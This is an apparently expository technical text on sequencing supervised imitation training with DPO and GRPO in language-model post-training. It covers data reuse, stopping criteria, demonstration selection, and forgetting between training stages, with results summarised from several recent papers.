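### Turning preferred answers into demonstrations

A team with 7,500 comparisons also has 7,500 preferred answers, and it can train a model to imitate them without collecting more data. This is most useful when the answers are off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote them. The model in training may then assign very low probability to both answers in a pair, and imitating the better one first brings the model closer to the data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes such a run, on comparisons originally gathered for a different family of image-and-text models. The model first imitated the preferred answers, and the resulting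 model was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

Reusing the preferred answers in both stages leaves DPO less room to make them more likely. When training raises a token's probability, the push on the model's score for that token is proportional to one minus its current probability. A preferred token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets 50 times the push of one that imitation has already raised to 0.99. After thorough imitation of the preferred answer, the remaining pressure falls mostly on the rejected one, so DPO may lower its loss mainly by making the rejected answer less likely. This helps only if the model was at some risk of writing that answer.

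In a small experiment on Shakespeare's sonnets, Feng and Yang compared using the same prompts in both stages with using separate prompts. The preferred answer in each pair was Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected one came from the model. They scored new continuations with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences match the original.

| Use of the sonnets | After imitation | After DPO | Gain |
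|---|---|---|---|
| All 131 for imitation, with 97 reused in comparisons | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| Half for imitation, with 65 others in comparisons | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |

DPO raised the score more when it used sonnets that the model had not already imitated, but the model that reused its imitation sonnets ended with a higher score because it had imitated twice as many. These differences are too small to be conclusive, since sampling repeatedly from a single model gave a standard deviation of 0.28 and the test had only 12 sonnets.

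Holding prompts back for preference learning can weaken the imitation stage, so final scores are a better comparison than the gain from DPO. Su and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their fresh prompts from a much larger pool, which let them keep all 20,000 demonstrations for imitation. A team with only a few thousand prompts can't do this.

### Several comparisons on one prompt

If a model writes four answers to a prompt and a judge rates them, the team can make six pairs instead of one. The Allen Institute tried this in 2024 with UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers per prompt. The extra pairs expanded it from about 64,000 comparisons to 180,000 and then to 383,000, with no new prompts. Models trained on the largest set performed about as well on average as those trained on the smallest, and scores on GSM8K and two other tests declined slightly. But adding comparisons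 with new prompts clearly improved performance.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, describes a similar attempt. Its developers added repeated prompts with varied answers to their DPO data, and performance fell slightly. In the sonnet experiment, Feng and Yang made 325 pairs from 65 prompts, using five rejected continuations for each. No amount of DPO on these pairs improved on the imitation-trained model.

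The extra pairs contain less information than the same number of independent pairs would. If a judge ranks four poems from best to worst, the ranking gives six pairs, but the three comparisons between neighbours determine the other three. The six pairs also contain only four different poems, so the model trains on each poem three times.

A budget of 6,000 comparisons could cover 6,000 prompts with one pair each or 1,000 prompts with six pairs each, and the second dataset is probably much less useful. If annotators charge per judgement, the money is better spent on new prompts.

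### Prompts that trained a reward model

A reward model learns from particular answers to particular prompts. If reinforcement learning reuses those prompts, the language model will write new answers to them, and the reward model may score these by their resemblance to the answers in its training data. It might also score them more accurately than answers to unfamiliar prompts, so reusing prompts could help or hurt.

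In some early experiments, the Allen Institute ran reinforcement learning on the same UltraFeedback prompts it had used to train the reward model. Two runs averaged 54.5 and 55.5, against 55.7 for the starting model. No comparable run used fresh prompts, so reusing prompts may not have caused the lower scores.

Nobody has to write or judge answers to fresh prompts at this stage, because the reward model does the scoring. A team can therefore use unlabelled prompts from real users, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It should also keep some labelled comparisons out of the reward model's training, since accuracy on pairs the model has already seen will overstate how well it judges new ones.

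### Dividing a pool of prompts

Duplicates have to be removed before the data is split. Su and colleagues found that 15 to 20% of one of their sources repeated material from two others, so assigning different datasets to different stages would have left unnoticed overlap. They removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, which catches only exact copies. Reworded problems would have passed, so their 0% condition may have contained some problems the model had already seen in different words.

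Ettinger and colleagues used a check looser than exact matching to keep test questions out of Olmo 3's training data. They flagged a match when a training example contained at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences. The same method can find near-copies among the prompts of two training stages, and these near-copies should all go to the same stage.

The team should then set aside the second-stage prompts before anyone writes demonstrations. With 10,000 prompts and money for 2,500 demonstrations, the team loses no demonstrations by doing this, because 7,500 prompts would have gone without one anyway. The choice is harder when the team could get a demonstration for every prompt. For GRPO with an automatic checker, the Lean result is a good reason to hold some prompts back. For DPO, the team can start by reusing prompts with new answers.

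Prompts written for demonstrations sometimes need changes before they work for reinforcement learning. One problem in the Lean data is to find the value of $\sum k^2/2^k$, and the correct Lean statement contains the answer, 6. A demonstration includes that number, but in GRPO the model would have to solve the problem before translating it. Su and colleagues therefore added the answer to such prompts. Without it, GRPO on its own had produced consistently poor statements for such problems.

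A team that reuses prompts should first test them on the imitation-trained model, since the original model's success rates are out of date by then. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had the model answer each reinforcement prompt eight times and removed those it solved more than five times. This filter has about a 96% chance of removing a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, and a 14% chance of removing one that it solves half the time. Losing those harder prompts is acceptable when prompts are plentiful, but a team with few prompts might remove only those the model solves all eight times. If the reward is graded, the team should look at how much the eight scores differ.

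If many reused prompts pass the filter, a short trial can show whether they are as good as fresh ones. The team starts two GRPO runs from the same imitation-trained model, one on reused prompts and the other on an equal number of new prompts with similar success rates, and repeats each run with a second seed. Matching the success rates separates the effect of familiarity from the effect of easy prompts, which the Lean experiment could not do.

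## Choosing demonstrations and deciding when to stop imitation training

Once a team has divided its data between the two stages and set aside prompts for preference learning, it has to choose its demonstrations and decide how many times to repeat them. Users get the model that comes out of preference learning, and the version that scores best after imitation may not score best after that second stage. Choosing a version by its score after imitation can therefore lead to a worse final model.

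### When a better imitation score leads to a worse model

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to see how often this happens. They started from instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, and the base version of Qwen3 4B. They first trained each model to imitate mathematics solutions from stronger models, then applied GRPO with an automatic checker.

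Heavy repetition of demonstrations raised the score after imitation but often lowered the final score. Mistral's imitation score kept rising for four passes through the data, but its final score stopped improving after two, and eight passes gave a worse final score than two. Qwen3's final score fell as imitation went on, although its imitation score was far above the base model's. In one comparison using Llama, the model trained on varied demonstrations without repetition scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 after imitation than the model trained on repeated ones, but 5.94 points higher after GRPO.

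Short solutions had a similar effect. They resembled what the model already wrote, so it learned them quickly and scored well after imitation. But after GRPO, it did worse than a model that had imitated solutions of mixed lengths.

Two passes through half the demonstrations beat one pass through all of them in most of the experiments, both after imitation and after GRPO. Repetition therefore seems to become harmful only after the second pass, at least for these models.

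### Predicting the final score

A single GRPO run in these experiments took up to five days on eight GPUs, so most teams can't run one from every checkpoint. Kang and colleagues recommend two predictors that need less compute. One is the imitation loss on held-out demonstrations. As training repeats the same data, the model can shift probability toward particular solutions and away from other good ones, so this loss may rise while accuracy is still improving.

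The other predictor is pass@64, the chance of getting at least one right answer in 64 attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has a pass@64 of 50% and the second almost 100%. GRPO can do much more with the second model, since most of its groups have mixed results. With $n$ sampled answers to a problem, $c$ of them right, the estimate is

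$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over problems. Four right answers in 256 give an accuracy of only 1.6%, but a pass@64 of 69%.

The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the score after GRPO, where 1 means the predictor ranked the models in exactly the right order.

| Predictor | Llama, different amounts of data and passes | Mistral, different amounts of data and passes | Llama, different datasets | Mistral, different datasets |
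|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after imitation | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Accuracy after imitation is a reasonable guide, but held-out loss and pass@64 are better. Each column covers only 10 to 17 models, so the small differences between those two mean little. Held-out loss has no entry for different datasets because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data, which makes the comparison unfair.

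Even pass@64 can fail to predict how training methods will rank after reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with many variants of the imitation loss. On Qwen3 1.7B, the variant with the best imitation score had the worst score after GRPO. Ranking the models by pass@k with a large $k$ didn't always predict their order after GRPO either.

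### Training until the loss stops falling

In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend a long imitation stage. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on up to 889,000 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, saved checkpoints along the way, and applied a variant of GRPO to each checkpoint. They then split the best score each checkpoint could reach into its score after imitation and the further gain possible from reinforcement learning.

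Nobody can train forever, so they estimated the ceiling by fitting a curve to each reinforcement run:

$$P(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{A-P_{\text{SFT}}}{1+(x/C)^{-B}}$$

Here $x$ is the computation spent on reinforcement, $P_{\text{SFT}}$ the score after imitation and $A$ the ceiling. The model gains half of its headroom, $A-P_{\text{SFT}}$, when $x$ equals $C$, and $B$ sets how sharply the curve rises. (Some of the fits include a small extra offset.)

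| Passes through 889,000 demonstrations | Score after imitation | Headroom | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

After four passes of imitation, for example, the model scored 77.3 and reinforcement could add another 6.7, for a ceiling of 84.0. Longer imitation reduced the gain available from reinforcement but raised the starting score by more, so the ceiling rose.

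Ding and colleagues advise switching from imitation training when the held-out loss is flat, which they define as within 2% of its lowest value (up to about 0.377 if the lowest is 0.37). A rise of up to 10%, to 0.407 in this example, is sometimes acceptable. With 102,000 easy problems, the ceiling was highest in this range of slight overfitting. When they continued to about 30 passes over the same problems, the headroom collapsed and the ceiling fell quickly.

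The estimated ceilings are fairly weak evidence for preferring four passes to a fifth of a pass. They differ by only 1.5 points, and the fitted curves missed later scores in the same runs by about 0.9 points on average. The evidence from Llama 3.2 3B is stronger because it uses measured scores. That model reached 70.4 when reinforcement learning began in the flat range and at most 65.5 when it began earlier. It had scored only 2.1 before any training, so it depended heavily on imitation.

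### Stopping after one to three passes

In biology, a much shorter imitation stage worked better. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected small language models to models of DNA, gene activity and proteins, then trained the combined models on worked examples and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar material. In the DNA task, models had to predict how a genetic variant leads to disease, and the unfamiliar questions involved molecular pathways they had not seen in training.

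One experiment trained each model for eight passes through 1,500 examples and varied how many of those passes used imitation, with the rest using GRPO. One to three imitation passes generally gave the best results on unfamiliar questions. On the DNA task, these splits reached about 78% accuracy, while eight passes of imitation alone reached 71% with Qwen3 1.7B and 68% with a small Gemma model. GRPO alone also did worse than a mixture.

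Each extra pass of imitation in this experiment replaced a pass of reinforcement, so the results can't show whether the harm came from too much imitation or too little reinforcement. But training with imitation alone produced a similar pattern. Qwen3 1.7B's score on familiar DNA questions rose from 68% after one pass to 90% after 16. Its score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 73% after two to four passes and was back at 68% after 32.

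A pass of GRPO also costs more than a pass of imitation, so the best split of a computing budget could be different.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues also favour a short imitation stage in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (2026). Zhang, Wu and Li cite that paper in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) as evidence that the diversity of a model's answers predicts its score after reinforcement learning better than accuracy does. A team following that idea would stop imitation training when the model's answers start to look alike, even if accuracy is still rising.

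### How much repetition explains

Training for four passes through 889,000 demonstrations is very different from training for three passes through 1,500. Even the earliest checkpoint in the table of ceilings had been trained on about 184,000 different solutions. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how often demonstrations are repeated rather than how long the imitation stage lasts.

Ding and colleagues' own results support this. They also trained on a random set of 102,000 demonstrations, with the same batch size and almost the same computation per step. Their checkpoints can be paired so that both models had processed the same number of demonstrations, counting repeats:

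| Demonstrations processed | Small set: after imitation | Small set: ceiling | Large set: after imitation | Large set: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184,000 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 69.2 | 82.5 |
| 369,000 | 74.5 | 77.6 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| 553,000 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 80.1 |
| 737,000 | 75.7 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
| 922,000 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 74.1 | 81.0 |

By the last row, the model had gone through the small set nine times and the large set about once. In every row, the small set gave a higher score after imitation but a lower ceiling, the pattern Kang and colleagues warn about. The rows come from only two imitation runs, though, and one of the gaps in the ceiling is just 0.4 points.

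The first row is harder to reconcile with the finding that training twice on half the data usually works better than training once on all of it. The model had made 1.8 passes through the small set by then, yet its ceiling was 5.6 points lower. The results may differ because these ceilings are projections for unlimited reinforcement learning, while Kang and colleagues compared finished runs. A team choosing between one pass and two should probably try both.

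New examples also help more than repetition in biology. When Fesser and colleagues gave Qwen3 1.7B a single pass through 4,000 to 20,000 protein examples, its score on unfamiliar species rose from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, with most of the gain in the first half. Unlike extra passes, extra examples never caused a decline.

This may also be why longer imitation kept helping Patel and colleagues' toy learner, which had nothing to memorize because it received a new example at every step. Wrong labels shifted the best split of computation towards reinforcement, so a team with unreliable demonstrations has another reason to stop imitation early.

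On two sets of science questions, ARC-C and GPQA-Diamond, Ding and colleagues' Qwen model reached 94% and 57% when reinforcement learning followed six passes of mathematics demonstrations, compared with 92% and 51% when it followed a fifth of a pass. Long imitation therefore helped on an unfamiliar subject, the opposite of the biology result, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Ding and colleagues suggest that base models gain more from long imitation than instruction-trained ones. The science questions may also reward general habits of reasoning, whereas an unseen disease pathway may require different knowledge.

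When to stop imitation also depends on how much computation is available. The four-pass checkpoint took 698 exaFLOPs to train (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations), while the earliest one took 35. If a team has only 100 exaFLOPs and stops imitation at 35, the fitted curve for that checkpoint, with $C=10$ and $B=0.7$, gives a score of about 79.7 after 65 exaFLOPs of reinforcement. Using all 100 on imitation gives about 73. The team should therefore switch long before the loss is flat, even though the earlier checkpoint has a lower ceiling.

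With a few thousand demonstrations, one to three passes is a sensible starting point. With hundreds of thousands and plenty of computation, a team can continue until the held-out loss stops falling. Either way, the team should save a checkpoint after each pass, or more often if the dataset is large, because going back to an earlier checkpoint takes much less computation than repeating the stage.

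### Sorting problems by difficulty

A team can choose which problems go to each stage, as well as how much data to use. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation for problems that the model can't yet solve reliably and reinforcement learning for those it can solve at least sometimes. The experiments used instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) with the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K.

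1. The model answers each problem 64 times. A problem is easy if the model gets it right at least 75% of the time, hard if it succeeds less than 25% of the time, and medium otherwise.
2. The model imitates solutions to the medium problems first, then simplified solutions to the hard ones. Together these form the Acquisition Set.
3. The model attempts the problems again. Those with at least one right answer form the Consolidation Set, which the team uses for GRPO.
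4. Problems with no right answer go into the Recycled Set. A stronger model finds the first mistake in a promising failed attempt, explains it, supplies the next step and writes a new solution. All of this becomes material for the next round of imitation.

To simplify a hard solution, the team scores each of its steps. A stronger model rates how important the step is and how big a jump it makes from the previous one, and the small model's loss measures how hard the step is to learn. Depending on these scores, the team keeps, expands, shortens or drops the step, or turns it into a separate exercise.

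After two rounds, the Qwen model averaged 49.7% on five tests, compared with 44.1% for GRPO alone and 47.0% for the best competing method. The Llama model averaged 48.5%, compared with 39.2% and 45.6%. Much of the gain came from simplifying the hard solutions, since using them unchanged lowered the averages to 44.0% and 40.2%. In a separate comparison, leaving problems where every attempt failed out of GRPO added 2.0 and 2.4 points, and recycling them added another 1.1 and 1.4.

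Leaving out the problems on which every attempt failed probably helped by making room for useful ones. The method also relies on a lot of text from a stronger model, and some of the improvement may come from that text rather than from the sorting.

Unsimplified solutions to hard problems helped the larger model in Ding and colleagues' experiments. With 102,000 demonstrations each, the best estimated ceilings were 78.8 for easy problems, 79.7 for a random mixture and 82.8 for hard problems. But the hard solutions averaged 8,532 tokens and the random ones 3,673, so the hard set took more than twice the computation per example. When both sets used a similar amount of computation, about 90 to 100 exaFLOPs, the ceiling was 78.1 for the hard set and 79.7 for the random set. Hard problems therefore look like a good choice for a team short of demonstrations but a poor one for a team short of computing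 time. For a very small model, the solutions may need rewriting first.

### Choosing solutions that differ

A team that generates demonstrations with other models usually has more correct solutions to a problem than it can use. Zhang, Wu and Li choose solutions that take different routes to the answer. A program uses fixed rules to label the steps in each solution, then turns the sequence of labels into a list of numbers representing which kinds of step occur, where they occur and which follow which. It groups similar solutions and selects from each group in proportion to the group's size. Within each group, it repeatedly picks the solution least like those it has already chosen.

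The researchers compared this varied selection with an equally large set of similar solutions, using the same reinforcement learning for both. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, variety raised pass@8 by 16.9 points on puzzle types absent from the imitation stage. Combining several models' styles could explain part of that gain, but when Qwen3 4B wrote every candidate solution, variety still raised pass@8 on ten mathematics tests by 3.4 to 6.2 points.

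A deliberately repetitive dataset is easy to beat, however, and few teams would choose one. On three public collections of solutions, the method also beat random selection and selection by several other measures of variety, with relative gains of 1.2 to 10.8% in average scores. A score of 50, for example, would rise to between 50.6 and 55.4. Selecting from 2.1 million solutions took about three hours on ordinary processors, so even a 1.2% gain may be worth the effort.

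The likely reason is that variety produces more GRPO groups with both right and wrong answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on varied solutions had mixed results on 54.7% of prompts, compared with 46.9% for the other model, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. That test used only 64 prompts, so the difference is five prompts.

### Giving some tokens more weight

Instead of removing demonstrations, a team can keep them all and change how much the model learns from each part. A solution by another model may take a turn that the model in training would almost never take. Imitating the steps before that turn is of little use for reinforcement, because the model will rarely continue in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reduce the weight of such steps with a method called PEAR:

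1. For each token in a demonstration, they divide its probability under the model in training by its probability under the model that wrote the demonstration.
2. They multiply these ratios over all the tokens that come later in the answer, with a slight discount for distance and limits on extreme values.
3. They multiply the token's imitation loss by the result.

If a token is followed by 20 more before the answer ends, and each of those 20 is 5% less likely under the model in training, the token gets a weight of $0.95^{20}\times0.999^{20}\approx0.35$, about a third of the usual weight.

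The demonstrations were about 100,000 correct solutions generated by Qwen3 8B. After imitation and GRPO, PEAR raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 base models on mathematics tests from 39 to 44% at 4 billion parameters and from 36 to 41% at 8 billion. It raised accuracy from 14 to 39% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning. That model differed most from Qwen3 8B, and ordinary imitation left it with very low scores, so PEAR may have mostly prevented damage from imitation.

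Weighting each token only by its own ratio lowered accuracy at 8 billion parameters from 36% to 30%. PEAR also needs token probabilities from the model that wrote the demonstrations, which may be unavailable if that model is closed. In a test on logic puzzles, substituting probabilities from a different Qwen3 model worked nearly as well.

### When people judge the answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from machine-written reasoning and automatic rewards. Kang and colleagues leave DPO for future work, and Ding and colleagues don't know whether their rule holds for demonstrations written by people. OpenAI did use human demonstrations for InstructGPT, training on them for 16 passes. The held-out loss started to rise after the first pass, but human ratings of the model's answers kept improving. Those ratings came before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether a shorter imitation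 stage would have produced a better final model.

Variety probably matters for human comparisons too, especially when the model writes both answers. If long imitation training makes the model write nearly the same poem twice, an annotator's choice between the two provides little information. A team can check for this before paying for comparisons by sampling two answers to about 100 prompts from each checkpoint and counting how often one is noticeably better.

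Human annotators can also sort prompts by difficulty in a simple way. If both poems about the chemical elements leave out boron, the annotator can mark the prompt for a demonstration instead of choosing the less bad poem. The 25% and 75% thresholds are less useful here because they depend on scoring 64 answers to every prompt. For 100 prompts, that means 6,400 human judgements, nearly a small team's whole comparison budget.

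With DPO, a team may not need a predictor. By Wang and colleagues' estimate of computing costs, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,500 comparisons costs about $2, so the team can run DPO from several imitation checkpoints and have people judge the final models. The training comparisons should include answers from all of those checkpoints, since otherwise the checkpoint that wrote the answers has an advantage.

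## How training in one stage damages what the other taught

A training stage can undo some of what an earlier stage taught, which researchers call forgetting. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, $t$, and the loss is $(t-1)^2$ in the first stage and $(t+1)^2$ in the second. The first stage moves $t$ to 1. The second then moves it to −1, where the second loss is 0 but the first is 4, for an average of 2. At $t=0$, both losses are 1, so the average is 1.

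Running the two stages again moves $t$ back and forth. Stopping the second stage halfway would work better, because $t$ passes through 0 on its way to −1. The two stages wouldn't conflict if each loss depended on a different number, because training on one loss wouldn't change the other. A language model has billions of parameters, so it isn't obvious how often two stages conflict this way.

### A proof that the conflict can persist

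Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that such a conflict can survive any amount of training. They score a model by a weighted average of its DPO loss and its imitation loss, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For some datasets,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\hat\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\hat\theta)\big]-\min_{\theta}\big[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)\big]\ \ge\ k>0$$

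where $\hat\theta$ is the model after $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ steps of imitation. The gap $k$ doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

The proof needs only one comparison, one demonstration and one parameter, $\theta$. The two prompts differ, and the model can give just two answers to each. Lowering $\theta$ makes the preferred answer more likely, and raising it makes the demonstrated answer more likely:

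$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big),\qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

With equal weights, the average loss is lowest at $\theta=-5$, where it is 2.58. Training starts at 0, and DPO lowers $\theta$ past −10, where its gradient weakens. The imitation stage then raises $\theta$ again, with its gradient near full strength until $\theta$ approaches 0. Over the same number of steps, imitation moves $\theta$ at least as far as DPO did, so $\theta$ ends at 0 or above, where the average loss is at least 2.85.

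This proves that damaging datasets exist, but not that they are common, because Fernando and colleagues built the conflict into their example on purpose. They also looked for conflicts in real data by matching prompts from a set of human-judged comparisons with similar prompts from a set of GPT-4 demonstrations. Some matched prompts had very different answers, but the prompts were similar mostly in sentence structure rather than meaning, and they call this evidence less conclusive than their example.

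The model in the theorem is also much simpler than a real language model. It computes probabilities from fixed features of each prompt and answer, whereas training a real model normally changes the features too. In the one-parameter example, the prompts compete only because they share that parameter, and a second parameter could let the model satisfy both.

Finally, the theorem covers only DPO followed by imitation, the reverse of the usual order. Teams train in this reversed order when they add demonstrations to a model that someone else has already aligned. In the usual order, the DPO loss would measure the model's drift from the imitation-trained model. This changes the loss, so the theorem doesn't apply.

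The experiments are more informative about ordinary training. Fernando and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with five passes of DPO and then one pass of imitation, and the final model was still biased towards the imitation loss. They propose training on both losses in one stage, which the next section covers.

### Reinforcement and the imitation loss

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) proved a result for each order of imitation and reinforcement. For the usual order, with imitation first, they assume that imitation has worked perfectly, so the model gives every answer exactly as often as the demonstrations do, and that reinforcement then finds the optimal balance between reward and the penalty for drifting. Under these assumptions, reinforcement can't lower the imitation loss,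 and it raises the loss whenever some of the model's answers earn more reward than others.

Suppose the demonstrations contain two versions of the poem about chemical elements, equally often, and one of them skips boron. After perfect imitation, the model writes each version half the time, and its imitation loss is 0.693. Reinforcement then gives the complete poem a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, with $\beta=1$. This raises the probability of the complete poem to 73%, and the imitation loss rises to 0.813 because the model no longer matches the even split in the demonstrations.

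A higher imitation loss isn't by itself evidence of harm. The loss is lowest when the model matches the data exactly, so any change from there raises it, whether the answers get better or worse. A team pays for comparisons or rewards because it wants the model to stop copying some of what the demonstrations contain.

For reinforcement followed by imitation, Niu and colleagues assume that reinforcement has reached a peak from which any move lowers the reward, and that imitation moves the model by at least some minimum amount. These assumptions almost directly imply that imitation lowers the reward. Real reinforcement runs often stop short of a peak, and new demonstrations could then raise the reward.

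Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, training it to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. The dataset has 10,657 sentences with labels from published linguistics work, and GRPO rewarded correct labels with +1 and wrong ones with −1. In the usual order, with imitation first, the imitation loss on test sentences jumped when GRPO began and eventually exceeded that of the untrained model. They report no accuracy for this run, so the model may have given wrong labels or given the right ones in different words.

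In the reverse order, the average reward fell from 0.385 before training to 0.343 after both stages, which means accuracy fell from about 69% to 67%. Both stages trained the model towards the same correct labels, so a conflict between their aims is a poor explanation for the drop. The settings of the imitation stage seem a likelier cause. The drop is small, and it comes from one very small model on one task.

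### Successive rounds of preference training

Two rounds of DPO can also interfere with each other, for example when a team trains a model to be helpful and later to be harmless. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four pairs of preferences, each in both orders. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, and the judgements in the other three datasets came mainly from people.

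The table shows how well the model kept the first preference. Each percentage is the share of held-out pairs for which training widened the gap in probability between the better and worse answers, compared with the original model. A score of 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | Order of training | First preference, after round one | First preference, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0 | 61.4 |
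| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3 | 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1 | 87.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4 | 84.1 |

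Five of the eight runs lost part of the first preference, and none fell back to 50%. The UltraFeedback preferences helped each other. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty score to 84.3%. But in HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered the helpfulness score to 38.1%. A team can check whether its two preferences conflict by scoring the model on the second preference after the first round.

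Individual pairs varied a lot around the average. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, the model's preference for the better answer still grew in 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. That preference shrank most in pairs where the model had been most confident, whereas in UltraFeedback it grew most in such pairs.

Whether the second round appears to damage what the first taught also depends on the measure. When PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness training came first, the share of helpfulness pairs that had improved fell by almost ten percentage points in the second round, but the average improvement doubled. This can happen when a minority of pairs improve a great deal while many others get slightly worse.

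Bhandari and colleagues also compared the directions in which each round's loss pushed the weights. In the one-parameter example, the two pushes can only point the same way or opposite ways. In the real model they were almost perpendicular, with angles between 88.4 and 90.4 degrees. This rules out direct opposition but doesn't explain the damage, because even unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space of 84 million trainable parameters. All the runs used one model and one random seed.

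### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Concern about forgetting in this kind of training goes back at least to InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their model worse than GPT-3, their starting model, on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this decline an alignment tax. Strengthening the drift penalty didn't fully restore the scores and lowered reward considerably, while mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning updates greatly reduced the declines.

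Those skills came from pretraining, so the InstructGPT results don't show that reinforcement erased what the demonstrations had taught. Most experiments since 2025 have found that imitation does more damage than reinforcement, although the InstructGPT results had made reinforcement seem the greater concern.

### Why on-policy training tends to forget less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either imitation or GRPO on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between new and old skills. As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on six older tests, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following, hardly changed. Imitation also improved the new skill but clearly lowered the older scores, most of all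 when the new skill was mathematics. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that work with images as well as text.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new prompts had moved from the original model's answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

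This is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

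Reinforcement tends to keep this distance small because it can only strengthen answers the model already gives. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time, by a second method 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Rewarding correct answers will mostly strengthen the first method. If every demonstration uses the second method, imitation will replace nearly everything the model would have written. The model learns to solve the problem either way, but imitation changes it far more.

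Shenfeld and colleagues then separately tested two features of GRPO, its use of the model's own answers and its use of wrong answers as negative examples. A method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, trained on correct and incorrect answers from outside the model, caused about as much forgetting as imitation. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the negative examples, which suggests that comparisons bought from another team could cause more forgetting than comparisons between the model's own answers.

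With the right demonstrations, imitation can preserve earlier learning as well as reinforcement does. For the image network, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the original model least, and imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement did.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage for GRPO on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the drift penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty isn't the main reason for the advantage. Imitating correct answers that the model had written before training still caused more forgetting than GRPO. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and took less computation than sampling them at every step.

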